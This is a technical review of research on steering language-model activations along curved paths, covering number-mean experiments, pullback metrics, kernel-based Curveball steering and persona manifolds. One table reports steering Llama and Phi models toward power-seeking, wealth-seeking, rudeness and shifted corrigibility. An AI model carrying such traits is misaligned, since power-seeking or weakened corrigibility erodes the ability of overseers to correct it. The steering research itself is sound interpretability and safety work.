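When a curve bends through only a few dimensions, a probe can also respond to values far from its own. To study how a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) trained a classifier with one probe for each of 150 possible counts. Its typical error was about 5 characters, and six directions accounted for 82% of the variation among the probes. Each probe responded most strongly near its own count, less at counts farther away, and slightly more again at counts farther still. The paper attributes this second rise to a rippled curve that has to fit into few dimensions.

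None of these probes establishes the shape by itself, because the experimenter usually assumes one in advance. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* introduces a way to compare candidate shapes for the same feature. The method found circles for some features used in reasoning about time, and lines or clusters for others.

### From a mean of 300 to a mean of 700

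In the steering experiment, Sarfati and colleagues took last-layer activations on lists with a mean of 300 and tried to shift the model's implied mean to 500 without changing the spread. They first added half the difference between the centroids for 300 and 700 to each activation. This moved the mean to 500 but raised the spread far above 100. When they instead moved the activations along a spline through the centroids for the nine means, the mean changed and the spread stayed near 100. The LessWrong researcher found the same pattern.

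This is a clear case of a steering vector changing something that nobody targeted. But the spline passes through the centroid for 500, so the spread there should be close to 100. Adding the difference between the centroids for 300 and 500 would move the average activation to the same point in a straight line. The failure comes from using the activations for 700 as a guide to those for 500. A harder test would leave the 500 centroid out of the spline and check whether the curve still gives the right output for 500.

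The widening itself is more surprising than it looks. Only a normalisation step and a linear map follow the last layer. If we ignore the normalisation, the halfway activation gives the average of the two sets of logits, as in the weekday example. For two exactly normal outputs with the same spread, that average is

$$-\frac12\left[\frac{(n-300)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(n-700)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = -\frac{(n-500)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{200^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

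The last term is the same for every $n$, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The remaining terms give a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original spread, so the straight path would have worked perfectly.

The widening must therefore come from some departure from this idealisation, and a small one is enough. Suppose that each output gives 99% of its probability to the normal distribution and spreads the other 1% evenly over all 1,000 numbers. The spread is then about 105 at each end but about 194 halfway between them. The average of the logits depends heavily on how much probability each output gives to the numbers the other favours, and the even background greatly raises that probability. The normalisation would, if anything, narrow the output, because the midpoint of two equally long activations is shorter than either, and rescaling it enlarges the logits. Comparing the tails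 of the model's outputs with those of a normal distribution would show whether such a background explains the result. If it does, the off-manifold account isn't needed here either.

A wide output isn't necessarily unnatural either. Sarfati and colleagues also ran lists whose first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and whose later numbers had a mean of 700. The implied mean moved quickly to 700, while the spread jumped and took about 300 tokens to settle back. The model was not simply averaging everything it had seen, since an observer who assumed one fixed normal distribution would still put the mean at 392 and the spread at 196 after 300 numbers from the new distribution. In a longer list of ten 1,000-number stretches that alternated between two distributions, the model adjusted faster at later switches. Keeping the spread at 100 is a reasonable goal for the experimenters, but the model leaves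 the curve of constant spread when it moves from 300 to 700 on its own.

### Steering with the probes instead

Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with the probe vectors, which they describe as working in the space of output distributions. In practice, they train the probes on the true mean of each list and still add a vector to the activation. The simplest version moves along one fixed direction:

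$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{w_{700} - w_{300}}{\|w_{700} - w_{300}\|}$$

This also pushed the outputs away from a spread of 100. One possible reason is that a good direction for reading a property can be a poor one for changing it. When two groups of activations are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear classifier divides the difference between their means by the variance in each direction. If the means differ by 1 along two axes, with variance 9 along the first and 1 along the second, the difference of means is $(1, 1)$ but the probe direction is $(1/9, 1)$. A step along the probe therefore moves almost entirely in the direction where natural activations vary least.

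Sarfati and colleagues followed the curve by making the steering direction depend on the target mean. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of probes, kept the main patterns in that table, and fitted a spline through them. The spline gives a weight for each of the nine probes at any intermediate mean, and the weighted sum of the probes is the steering direction. Steering this way kept the spread near 100 as the mean went from 300 to about 500, but not beyond.

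The LessWrong researcher could not tell exactly which method Sarfati and colleagues had used and tried one from their appendix, setting the size of the push to match the distance between the centroids. This method kept the spread fairly steady over a substantial range, while pushing in a fixed direction did not. Both methods ended at the same point, so the appendix method improved only the path there. Peronnet, whose notebook *The Shape of Beliefs* repeats the study, also notes that some of the original settings are unclear.

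Dual steering is a more principled way to steer through outputs. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) proves that, of all the activations at which a probe gives a chosen reading, dual steering picks the one that best preserves the off-target part of the output. In one of its examples, pushing the activation in a straight line raised the probability of the unrelated word "friend", while dual steering did not. Sarfati and colleagues' weighted sum of probes has no such guarantee. For this task the activation curve is the better choice, since it preserved the spread over the whole range and both approaches need the same labelled lists.

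### From lists of numbers to ordinary concepts

The curve is easy to find and follow in this task because the experimenters control the mean, a single token expresses each possible answer, and the correct output is known for every input. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to numerical settings and that continuous scales are harder to identify in natural language. Steering refusal or sycophancy also has no obvious counterpart to the spread, which has a known correct value and should stay fixed while the mean is steered.

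Gupta and colleagues found that steering around the weekday circle changed the output smoothly near the end of the model but in steps at earlier layers. Sarfati and colleagues steered at the last layer, so the smooth change they saw in the mean doesn't show that earlier layers compute with the curve.

Even within this task, the effects of mean and spread don't simply add. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for any pair of mean and spread by adding the shift along the mean curve to the shift along the spread curve, but the predictions didn't match the true centroids. In the LessWrong rerun, the errors grew with distance from the point where the two curves cross. A path fitted at a spread of 100 may therefore be wrong at a spread of 200. Modell's method assumes that the concept of interest adds to everything else in the activation, so a similar interaction would undermine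 it too.

Of the two, Modell's steering experiment is nevertheless closer to ordinary knowledge. He took 1,400 songs, films and books and added $100\,\phi(z)$ to the activation at the last token of each title, for every year $z$ from 1950 to 2020 and at every layer. He measured the probability that the model would complete a sentence about the release date with a year within two years of $z$. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade, and had disappeared by layer 20 of 32. Steering hardly changed the probability that the model answered with a year, whether or not it was near $z$, except when the target was in the 1950s.

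This shows that the directions Modell found affect the model's answers about real works, even at layers well before the output. It doesn't show that the curve is needed, because the experiment doesn't compare it with steering in a straight line along the year direction. By his definitions, adding $\phi(z)$ once would move an average activation to where activations for works from year $z$ typically lie. If the multiplier of 100 is on that scale, the steered activations moved in the directions given by the curve but ended up far from it.

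## Finding the path from the model's outputs

A pullback metric measures how much each small step in activation space changes the model's next-token probabilities, and those measurements determine the path. This method needs no preset shape or order. Rotation, by contrast, assumes a sphere, and the weekday and number curves run through averages of labelled activations in an order the experimenters chose.

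### Three metrics and their shortest paths

Wurgaft and colleagues treat each way of steering as a choice of the metric $G$ that measures the length of a path $\pi(t)$:

$$G_{\text{flat}} = I, \qquad G_{\text{density}}(h) = \frac{1}{a\,\rho(h)+b}\,I, \qquad G_{\text{pullback}}(h) = J(h)^\top J(h) + \epsilon I.$$

As before, $\rho(h)$ is large where natural activations are common. The Jacobian $J(h)$ contains the derivatives of the square roots of the output probabilities with respect to the entries of the activation $h$. The constant $\epsilon$ is small and positive.

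The flat metric gives straight lines. The density metric bends paths towards regions where activations are common, but at each point it weights every direction equally. The pullback metric weights directions by how much they change the output. If $\dot\pi$ is the path's velocity, $J\dot\pi$ is the rate at which the output moves through Hellinger space, so apart from the $\epsilon$ term, the length of the path is the distance the output travels in that space.

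Wurgaft and colleagues defined the density and pullback metrics but did not compute shortest paths under either. Instead, they used the fitted spline and the search from outputs back to activations.

A path that changes the output as little as possible need not pass through the answers in between. If the model is certain of Monday at one end and of Thursday at the other, the shortest route through all possible outputs moves probability directly from Monday to Thursday. Passing through certainty of Tuesday and then of Wednesday is three times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid the direct route by measuring output distance only along their fitted output curve, but this again requires the labels and their order. Without such a curve, the pullback metric favours the same jump between distant answers that they criticise in linear steering.

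### A direction that the output ignores

Take an activation with two entries, $x$ and $y$, and a model that can say only "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is $\sin^2 x$, and $y$ has no effect. The square roots of the two probabilities are $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}\cos x & 0\\ -\sin x & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A step's length is the distance it moves in $x$, regardless of how far it moves in $y$, so the distance between $(0,0)$ and $(0,100)$ is zero. There is no single shortest path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, because the straight path has length 1 and so does a path that goes out to $y=100$ and back while $x$ rises steadily.

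Adding $\epsilon I$ gives movement in $y$ a small length and makes the straight line the only shortest path. A path that detours in two straight pieces through the point $(0.5, d)$ has length $\sqrt{1+\epsilon+4\epsilon d^2}$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the value that Oozeer and colleagues use, a detour to $d=1$ adds 0.2% to this length. A detour to $d=10$ adds only 18%, although it makes the path 20 times as long in ordinary distance.

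A language model has far more free directions than this. The weekday output has eight probabilities that sum to 1, so it can vary in only seven independent ways. At any point, at least 4,089 of the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama 3.1 8B activation therefore don't affect the weekday output to first order. In those dimensions, only the $\epsilon$ term, which is the flat metric, determines the path.

### Learning the metric from output distances

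Computing $J$ requires differentiating through the rest of the model at every point on the path. Oozeer and colleagues replace that calculation with a small neural network, an encoder $\varphi$, that maps an activation to a short list of numbers. They train it so that the distance between two encodings matches the Hellinger distance $d_{ij}$ between the two outputs, mainly by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\Big[\big(\|\varphi(h_i)-\varphi(h_j)\| - d_{ij}\big)^2 e^{-0.1\,d_{ij}}\Big].$$

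The encoder's Jacobian then replaces $J$ in the metric. The path starts as a straight line of 50 steps, and an optimiser moves the interior points until the path is as short as possible.

Training needs no prompt labels and no decision about whether the answers form a line or a loop. It does need a list of the possible answer tokens, and the experimenters still used labelled centroids as the endpoints of each path. The weekday encoder was trained on only 49 distinct questions, each in 21 phrasings, which is one reason Oozeer and colleagues don't claim to have found a true manifold.

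They repeated the four counting tasks at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The energy below measures distance from natural outputs, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, but on a different scale.

| Task (number of answers) | Energy, straight | Energy, spline | Energy, learned metric | Answers in between visited, spline | Answers in between visited, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 37% | 63% |
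| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 82% | 50% |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 59% | 28% |
| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 95% | 14% |

The learned metric gave the most natural outputs on the two tasks with few answers and the least natural on the two with many. Its path also visited a smaller share of the intermediate answers as the number of answers grew, as one would expect from a metric that favours direct routes. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines looked natural on the larger tasks because they barely moved the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the baselines also barely moved the model on the weekdays task and scored badly there. The researchers trained only one encoder per task, so they can't rule out poor training as a cause.

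The spline did no better than the straight line on weekdays, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had found that its energy was 2.7 times lower. In this version, a weekday was the model's top prediction at only 4–5% of the points on either path. Both paths replaced only 64 components of the activation. Because each question was phrased in 21 ways, those components may have missed much of what determines the answer.

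### The path or the replacement

The learned path replaced all 4,096 components of the activation while the baselines replaced fewer, which makes its advantage hard to interpret. At the end of the weekday paths, the target day had a probability of 0.20 with the learned metric and 0.05 with the baselines. For ages, the probabilities were 0.79 and 0.14. The paths end at the same centroids with every method, so these differences come entirely from how much of the activation the experimenters replaced. A straight line that replaced the whole activation would have ended with the same probabilities as the learned path.

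The energies may have the same cause. For the weekdays task, Oozeer and colleagues also trained 15 encoders on the 64 components, seven of them with output distances. All 15 gave almost exactly the straight line's energy. Wurgaft and colleagues' straight line did replace the whole activation. Its energy of 0.93, divided by the 50 points on the path, is 0.019. If the energies in the table are averages over points, that is much closer to the learned path's 0.009 than to the baseline's 0.101. Oozeer and colleagues list a straight line with full replacement among the experiments to run next.

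For weekdays, they checked the encoder against the exact pullback metric, which they computed by differentiating through the last few layers. The two metrics gave the same energy to four decimal places, and their paths differed on average by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The encoder may be an excellent substitute, or neither path may have moved far from the straight line on which both started.

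The optimiser makes the second possibility more plausible. When it calculates how to move a point, it treats the metric there as constant, so it ignores how moving the point to where the metric is smaller could shorten the path. Under the density metric, such an optimiser would never leave a straight line if it started on one. The pullback metric also depends on direction, so its paths can bend, but they are not exact shortest paths. Measuring how far each path lies from the straight line would show which possibility is correct.

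### Steering by the cheapest step

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use a pullback metric without choosing an endpoint. Their method takes a series of small steps, each of which raises the probability of a concept while changing the rest of the output as little as possible. They measure the change in output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a small step $\delta$,

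$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $J$ now contains the derivatives of the logits and $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. This $G$ is the Fisher information metric of the output, pulled back to the activation. It is the matrix that dominates Azizi and colleagues' steering Hessian, here for a single input. It is also four times the Hellinger version $J^\top J$, if that version covers the whole vocabulary instead of a short list of answers.

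Let $g$ be the gradient of the concept's score with respect to the activation. To raise the score by an amount $c$, the step must satisfy $g\cdot\delta = c$. The step that does so with the smallest KL divergence is

$$\delta^* = \frac{c\;G^{-1}g}{g^\top G^{-1} g}.$$

With the flat metric, $G=I$, this becomes ordinary gradient ascent, $\delta = c\,g/\|g\|^2$.

For example, let $g = (1,1)$ and $c=1$, and suppose that the output is nine times as sensitive to the first entry as to the second, so $G = \mathrm{diag}(9,1)$. Gradient ascent steps by $(0.5, 0.5)$, for a KL divergence of 1.25. The pullback step is $(0.1, 0.9)$, for a divergence of 0.45. Both steps change the concept by the same amount, but the pullback step causes about a third of the divergence because it moves mostly in the direction to which the output is less sensitive. It also moves the activation 28% farther in Euclidean distance.

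Inverting $G$ causes problems when some directions have almost no effect on the output. In GPT-2 Small, the largest eigenvalue of $G$ was roughly 50 to 95 million times the smallest. Wang and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the identity before inverting, and scale it to the eigenvalues of $G$ so that the result doesn't depend on the units of the activations. After each step they recompute the gradient and, in GPT-2, the whole metric, so the path can bend. Each step is locally the most efficient under the metric, but the whole path need not be the shortest one to its endpoint.

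### What the pullback step gains

Wang and colleagues tested three changes to verbs, from forms like "run" to forms like "runs", "running" and "ran". In contexts taken from web text, they steered until the changed forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the combined probability of the original and changed forms. They measured the KL divergence over all other tokens. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's divergence to that of the pullback method. The brackets give the share of cases in which the pullback method's divergence was lower. The table covers layers 3 to 11 of GPT-2 Small and early and middle layers of the two larger models.

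| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same procedure with a flat metric | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| Turner and colleagues' single-pair addition | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| ReFT, a trained intervention | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| The best of five baselines in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

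The flat-metric row best isolates the effect of the geometry, because the two procedures differ only in the metric. Both compute a new gradient for every input, so adapting to the input doesn't explain the gain. But in Qwen3 the flat version disturbed the output more than contrastive activation addition did, so 2.45 is an improvement over a weak alternative.

Even in GPT-2, where the researchers computed the metric exactly, contrastive activation addition did better in about three cases out of ten. The comparisons also exclude cases where either method failed to reach the target probability, which may be the harder cases.

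Wang and colleagues prove that, for small steps, steering under a flat metric always produces at least as much total KL divergence as steering under $G$, so some advantage for $G$ was almost guaranteed. The experiments show that the advantage persists at steps large enough to be useful and appears in the off-target tokens. In a separate study on small artificial models, the steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the distance within which the theory guarantees the KL approximation, but they still pointed in almost exactly the best direction (cosine 0.997 or higher).

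The pullback metric's advantage over the flat metric depends on depth. It was no longer statistically significant three-quarters of the way through the models, at layer 24 of Llama 3 8B and layer 27 of Qwen3 8B. The pullback metric is closer to flat there than in early layers, so there is less to correct. Oozeer and colleagues steered even later, at layer 28 of 32. If the same pattern holds for counting questions, they tested the pullback metric where it has little advantage.

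### What it costs

Steering with a vector takes one vector addition per token. Computing the exact weekday metric took Oozeer and colleagues about three GPU-minutes for each pair of days, compared with about 30 seconds for the encoder. The exact calculation needs one backward pass through the last layers for every output, at every point on the path and in every round of optimisation. With eight outputs, 50 points and up to 200 rounds, one weekday path can take up to 80,000 backward passes. For ages, which have 92 outputs, the maximum is 920,000.

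Oozeer and colleagues also trained a network to produce a whole path in about 50 milliseconds. Its paths curved far from the straight line without following the metric, so the team left them out of the results.

Wang and colleagues avoid building $G$ for the larger models. They keep about 1,000 tokens that hold most of the probability, approximate the metric with 50 directions and compute the Jacobian only once per path. This reduces the computation to a few hundred partial forward passes per case. Each case is one next-token prediction, so repeating the procedure for every token of a 200-token answer would take tens of thousands of partial passes.

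### Natural outputs from unnatural activations

Suppose the natural activations in the yes-or-no example lie on a half circle from $(0,0)$ through $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(1,0)$. The shortest path under the pullback metric with its $\epsilon$ term is still the straight line between the ends. Each point on that line gives the same output as the point of the half circle directly above it, so the line gets a perfect naturalness score if the score is based on outputs, even though its midpoint is 0.5 from the nearest natural activation. The shortest path under the density metric would follow the half circle if that metric made steps off it, on average, at least 1.57 times as long as steps along it.

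Oozeer and colleagues write in their glossary that the pullback metric heavily penalizes moves off the manifold because the encoder compresses those directions. Their formula implies the opposite, since compressed directions have small eigenvalues and the metric therefore penalizes moves along them only lightly.

Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that moving activations in most directions has little effect on the model's outputs. By a measure based on how evenly the metric's eigenvalues are spread, about 18 of 768 directions accounted for most of the sensitivity at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, and 131 did at layer 11. In the larger models, the figure was three to six of 4,096, although the approximation could detect at most 50. The metric provides little information about the remaining directions.

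Natural outputs can come from unnatural activations in practice too. When Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that produce chosen outputs, they had to discourage much longer activations that also produced them, and Liu and Chen's added pathways gave correct answers through the wrong mechanism. The main results of Oozeer and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are based only on outputs, so they can't reveal such cases. One remedy would be to replace $\epsilon I$ with a multiple of the density metric, so that the path follows natural activations wherever the output doesn't determine it.

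Oozeer and colleagues defend the metric by arguing that two activations with the same output are equivalent in behaviour. That holds for the token whose probabilities they measure, but the later layers also use attention to pass information from each token's activation to the tokens that follow. A direction with no effect on whether the next word is "Thursday" may still carry the tone of the conversation, or an instruction that matters two sentences later. The pullback step favours such directions if they also raise the concept's score, because moving along them adds little distance under the metric.

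Measuring only the next token can therefore understate how much a method changes a whole answer. A metric that added up the changes in the next ten or twenty predictions would penalize some of these moves, but it would take more computation. Because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest describing longer outputs by the model's "beliefs", such as how sycophantic its replies tend to be. A pullback metric for sycophancy would need a measure of that kind, because no short list of answer tokens captures sycophancy.

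## Curved paths for personality traits and behaviours

Weekdays and numerical means come in an order, so an experimenter can draw a curve through their centroids. Rudeness and power-seeking have no such order, and an experimenter usually has two groups of activations for each, one with the behaviour and one without. Two centroids determine only a straight line, so any curve has to come from the shape of the activations.

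### A straight line in a larger space

Raval and colleagues obtain their curve from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two activations. In Curveball Steering they use the polynomial kernel

$$k(x,y) = (x\cdot y + \gamma)^p, \qquad p = 2 \text{ or } 3.$$

With $p=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the kernel expands to $1 + 2\,x\cdot y + (x\cdot y)^2$. This is the dot product of two much longer vectors. Each contains one activation's entries and all products of two of those entries, up to constant factors. An activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 entries, so there are about 2.1 million such products, but the kernel gives the dot product without computing any of them. The larger space is useful because a curved shape can be flat there. For example, points on a circle satisfy $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = r^2$, which is linear in the squares of the entries.

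The method has six steps:

1. Compute the kernel between every pair of 1,500 to 2,000 stored activations.
2. Find the 20 directions in the longer space along which these activations vary most (kernel PCA). Every activation $h$ now has 20 coordinates, $\phi(h)$.
3. Average the coordinates of each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the steering direction $\hat z$.
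4. While the model generates text, compute the coordinates of the last token's activation and add $\alpha\hat z$.
5. Turn the shifted coordinates back into an activation with an approximate inverse, $\phi^{-1}$.
6. Add back the residual $h - \phi^{-1}(\phi(h))$, the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates miss.

Together, steps 4 to 6 give

$$h' = h + \big[\phi^{-1}(\phi(h) + \alpha\hat z) - \phi^{-1}(\phi(h))\big].$$

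Curveball therefore still adds a vector to the activation, but the vector depends on the activation's starting value. With $p=1$ the bracket is the same for every activation, so the method becomes ordinary addition within 20 directions.

The inverse can only be approximate, because most points in kernel space correspond to no activation. For example, the kernel represents an activation with a single entry $x$ by $(\sqrt2\,x,\; x^2)$. Halfway between the points for $x=0$ and $x=2$ is $(\sqrt2,\, 2)$. Matching its first entry requires $x=1$, which gives $(\sqrt2,\, 1)$, so no activation matches it exactly. The closest is $x=1.32$. A straight line in kernel space therefore becomes an uneven path through activations, and the kernel does not guarantee that this path follows the data.

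Raval and colleagues describe two inverses. For synthetic data they average the stored activations $h_i$, with more weight on those whose coordinates $z_i$ are close to the target $z$:

$$\phi^{-1}(z) = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z - z_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

They use kernel ridge regression for activations from language models, although they describe the weighted average as more stable for steering. The weighted average always stays within the region that the stored activations span. By default, $\sigma$ is the median distance between stored points, so a point at that distance still gets 61% of the maximum weight. The average therefore draws on nearly the whole dataset and lies near its centre, and the residual contains almost everything specific to the current activation.

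The residual also weakens the claim that the steered activation stays on a curved surface. Suppose an activation lies $0.2r$ outside the weekday circle at Monday, and a perfect version of the method moves it to Thursday. The residual, which pointed outwards at Monday, points mostly inwards at Thursday, so the activation ends up $0.18r$ inside the circle. Keeping the residual's direction fixed is harmless only when the surface is nearly flat or the residual is small.

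### The synthetic sphere

To isolate the effect of curvature, Raval and colleagues generated two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere with radius $10/\kappa$, added a little noise and placed the sphere in 512 dimensions with a random linear map. They varied $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20. At each setting they measured the distance from the steered points to the centroid of the target class and the average distance to the nearest original points.

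Linear steering and Curveball performed similarly below $\kappa=2$. Linear steering deteriorated sharply above $\kappa\approx 8$, and above $\kappa=10$ its steered points were about three times as far from the original points as Curveball's were. Curveball was at least as close to the target centroid as linear steering in 72.9% of the settings.

Much of this gap probably comes from overshooting. At $\kappa=20$ the sphere's radius is 0.5, so no two points are more than 1 apart, unless the random map also enlarges the sphere. Any linear push longer than 1 goes past the target class, and a push of 20 moves a point 40 radii. Linear steering would also overshoot on a flat sheet of that size. Curveball can't, because its inverse returns an average of the original points. The two methods' strengths also have different units, since linear steering's measures distance between activations and Curveball's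 measures distance between kernel coordinates. A comparison could separate the effects of curvature and scale by first choosing the strength at which each method brings points closest to the target, then measuring how far those points are from the sphere.

### Ten of sixteen comparisons

For the language model experiments, Raval and colleagues used another model to generate 2,067 to 3,343 multiple-choice questions for each of four behaviours and 3,977 to 4,889 prompts for each of four traits. Each prompt had a neutral answer and one that strongly expressed the trait. They steered Llama 3.2 1B at layer 10 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini at layer 22. The linear baseline was the difference of means, scaled to length one.

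For the behaviours, the table gives the largest rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the traits, it gives the rise in a judge model's score out of 100.

| | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | **47** | 16 | **14.9** | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | **28** | 15 | **6.7** | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | **24** | 14 | **25.4** | 0.6 |
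| Corrigibility | 17 | **21** | **93.4** | 2.1 |
| Sadness | **19.5** | 15.4 | **100** | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | **41.4** | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | **54.9** | 75 | **85** |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | **85.7** | **100** | 61 |

Raval and colleagues conclude that Curveball consistently outperforms linear steering, but in their March 2026 table it has the larger effect in 10 of 16 comparisons, ties in one and has the smaller effect in five. Its advantage is mostly in multiple-choice answers, where it has the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. On free text it has the larger effect in three of eight, and on Llama its average gain across the four traits is 28 points, against 49 for linear steering. The paper's discussion also gives scores of 12 for excitement and 17 for sadness, which don't match any values in the table.

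The Phi results need particular caution. Linear steering moved the multiple-choice answers by less than 3 points but raised the trait scores by 61 to 90 points, so the model responds to fixed vectors. This pattern would appear if the multiple-choice baseline was tested over too narrow a range of steering strengths. A mean rise of 100 points in a trait score is possible only if every unsteered answer scored 0 and every steered answer scored 100. Seven of the eight Phi trait scores are multiples of five, which suggests that the judge scored very few answers.

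Each behaviour figure in the table is the best result at any steering strength, so the table also favours the method that tolerates the strongest steering. Neither the probability of an answer letter nor the trait score measures whether the model could still write coherent text at that strength.

### What the distortion ratio measures

The wider argument of Raval and colleagues is that activations are curved, and their evidence is the distortion ratio. They trained several variational autoencoders on the activations for each of four behaviours. Such a network has an encoder, which compresses an activation into a short code $z$, and a decoder $f$, which turns the code back into an activation. A step in the code is as long as the change it causes in the decoded activation, which again is a pullback metric, $g(z) = J^\top J$, where $J$ now contains the derivatives of the decoder. For 500 random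 pairs of activations per behaviour they computed

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{geo}}(z_1, z_2)}{\|z_1 - z_2\|},$$

the length of the shortest path under this metric divided by the straight-line distance between the codes. They found many pairs with $R$ well above 1 and different distributions for different behaviours, and they take this as a rejection of flat geometry.

The numerator is a length in activation space, while the denominator is a length in code space. The ratio is therefore 1 on flat data only if the decoder preserves distances, and the training objective works against that, because it pulls the codes towards a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Suppose the activations lie on a perfectly flat sheet, with a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 10 along the other. A decoder that just restores the scale is $f(z) = (2z_1, 10z_2)$, so

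$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 100\end{pmatrix}.$$

All shortest paths are straight, but $R$ is 2 for pairs along the first axis, 10 for pairs along the second and 7.2 for pairs at 45° to both. Flat data can thus produce the large ratios, wide spread among pairs and differences between behaviours that Raval and colleagues attribute to curvature.

Dividing by the distance between the decoded activations, $\|f(z_1) - f(z_2)\|$, would fix this. The ratio would be exactly 1 for every pair on the flat sheet and more than 1 only if the surface bends. Regions with little data would still look more distorted than they are, because the metric also adds length where the decoders disagree.

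### Different regions, different vectors

The weakness of this ratio doesn't show that activations are flat, and Raval and colleagues have more direct evidence that one vector doesn't suit every activation. For the corrigibility questions in Llama, they clustered the activations without the behaviour and computed a separate difference-of-means vector between each cluster and its paired examples. These vectors pointed well away from the global one and formed groups of their own. When the team took a tiny Curveball step from each activation, the step directions also fell into distinct groups. They conclude that a fixed vector is a compromise between regions, and that Curveball adapts to each region automatically.

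The groups may simply reflect the answer letters. Both members of a pair contain the same question with different answers, so if one ends in "A", the other ends in "B". If the activations come from the answer letter, as in Panickssery and colleagues' method, they may cluster by letter. The vector for the "A" cluster then contains the behaviour plus a shift from A to B, and the vector for the "B" cluster contains the behaviour plus the opposite shift. If the behaviour component has length 1 and the letter component has length 2 at right angles to it, each cluster's vector has a cosine of only 0.45 with the global vector, and the two cluster vectors have a cosine of −0.6 with each other. This happens even though the data are flat and the behaviour has a single direction. The global vector is better in this case because averaging cancels the letter shifts.

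Raval and colleagues report clearer clustering for the multiple-choice behaviours than for the traits, which involve no answer letters. This fits the answer-letter explanation but doesn't prove it, since the questions for each behaviour also cover a dozen topics, which could produce clusters too. Counting the letters in each cluster would settle it. Corrigibility on Llama is also an odd choice of example, because it is the one multiple-choice comparison in which the fixed vector did better.

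The most useful finding here may be a diagnostic that takes little compute and can be run before any steering. For each concept, the researchers computed the rank correlation between how far Curveball moved each activation and how far that activation was from its paired example. On Llama the correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for the three behaviours on which Curveball did better, −0.42 for corrigibility and between 0.00 and 0.14 for the four traits. A cut-off between 0.14 and 0.38 would have picked the better method for every concept except sadness, but eight concepts in one model are too few to establish a rule.

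### A route through other personas

*PersonaManifold* starts with about 2,000 personas instead of two groups, so there are many points between any two endpoints. Each persona is a short description used as the system prompt, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony". Three-quarters come from a collection of synthetic personas and the rest are literary characters. The model answers 40 questions as each persona. The experimenters take the activation at the last token of every answer, subtract the activation from an answer without a persona, and average the differences.

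They then join each persona to its nearest neighbours. The length of a link depends on how the personas around it vary. If $v_a$ are the main directions of variation near persona $x$ and $\lambda_a$ the variances along them, a step $\delta$ has length

$$\|\delta\|_{g(x)} = \sqrt{\sum_a \frac{(v_a\cdot\delta)^2}{\lambda_a + \epsilon}},$$

so a step in a direction in which personas often differ is short, and a step in a rare direction is long. To steer from one persona to another, the experimenters find the shortest route along the links, smooth it into a curve $\gamma(t)$ and add a point of that curve to the model's activations, scaled to a length between those of the two endpoints.

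The geometry is modestly useful for measuring how similar personas are. The experimenters collected the personas' answers to 150 other questions and built 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor, a persona that behaves like it and one that behaves differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, graph distance identified the similar persona 68.2% of the time, compared with 64.3% for Mahalanobis distance, 62.1% for ordinary distance and 50% for guessing. The triplets should be easy, since the dissimilar persona is at least three times as far from the anchor in behaviour as the similar one, so none of these distances predicts a persona's behaviour well.

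The steering test compares paths between the same two endpoints, so the choice of target cannot explain any difference between them. For 50 pairs of endpoints whose route is long relative to the straight line, the experimenters sampled 10 points on each path and generated at least 20 dialogue turns at each point. They scored coherence (the average similarity of the answers at one point to each other), smoothness (the share of steps in which a personality score moves towards the target) and adherence (how close the points are to observed personas). The Llama results are typical of the three models.

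| Path between the two personas | Coherence | Smoothness | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Graph route, ordinary distances | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Graph route, unsmoothed | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Graph route, variance-scaled and smoothed | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

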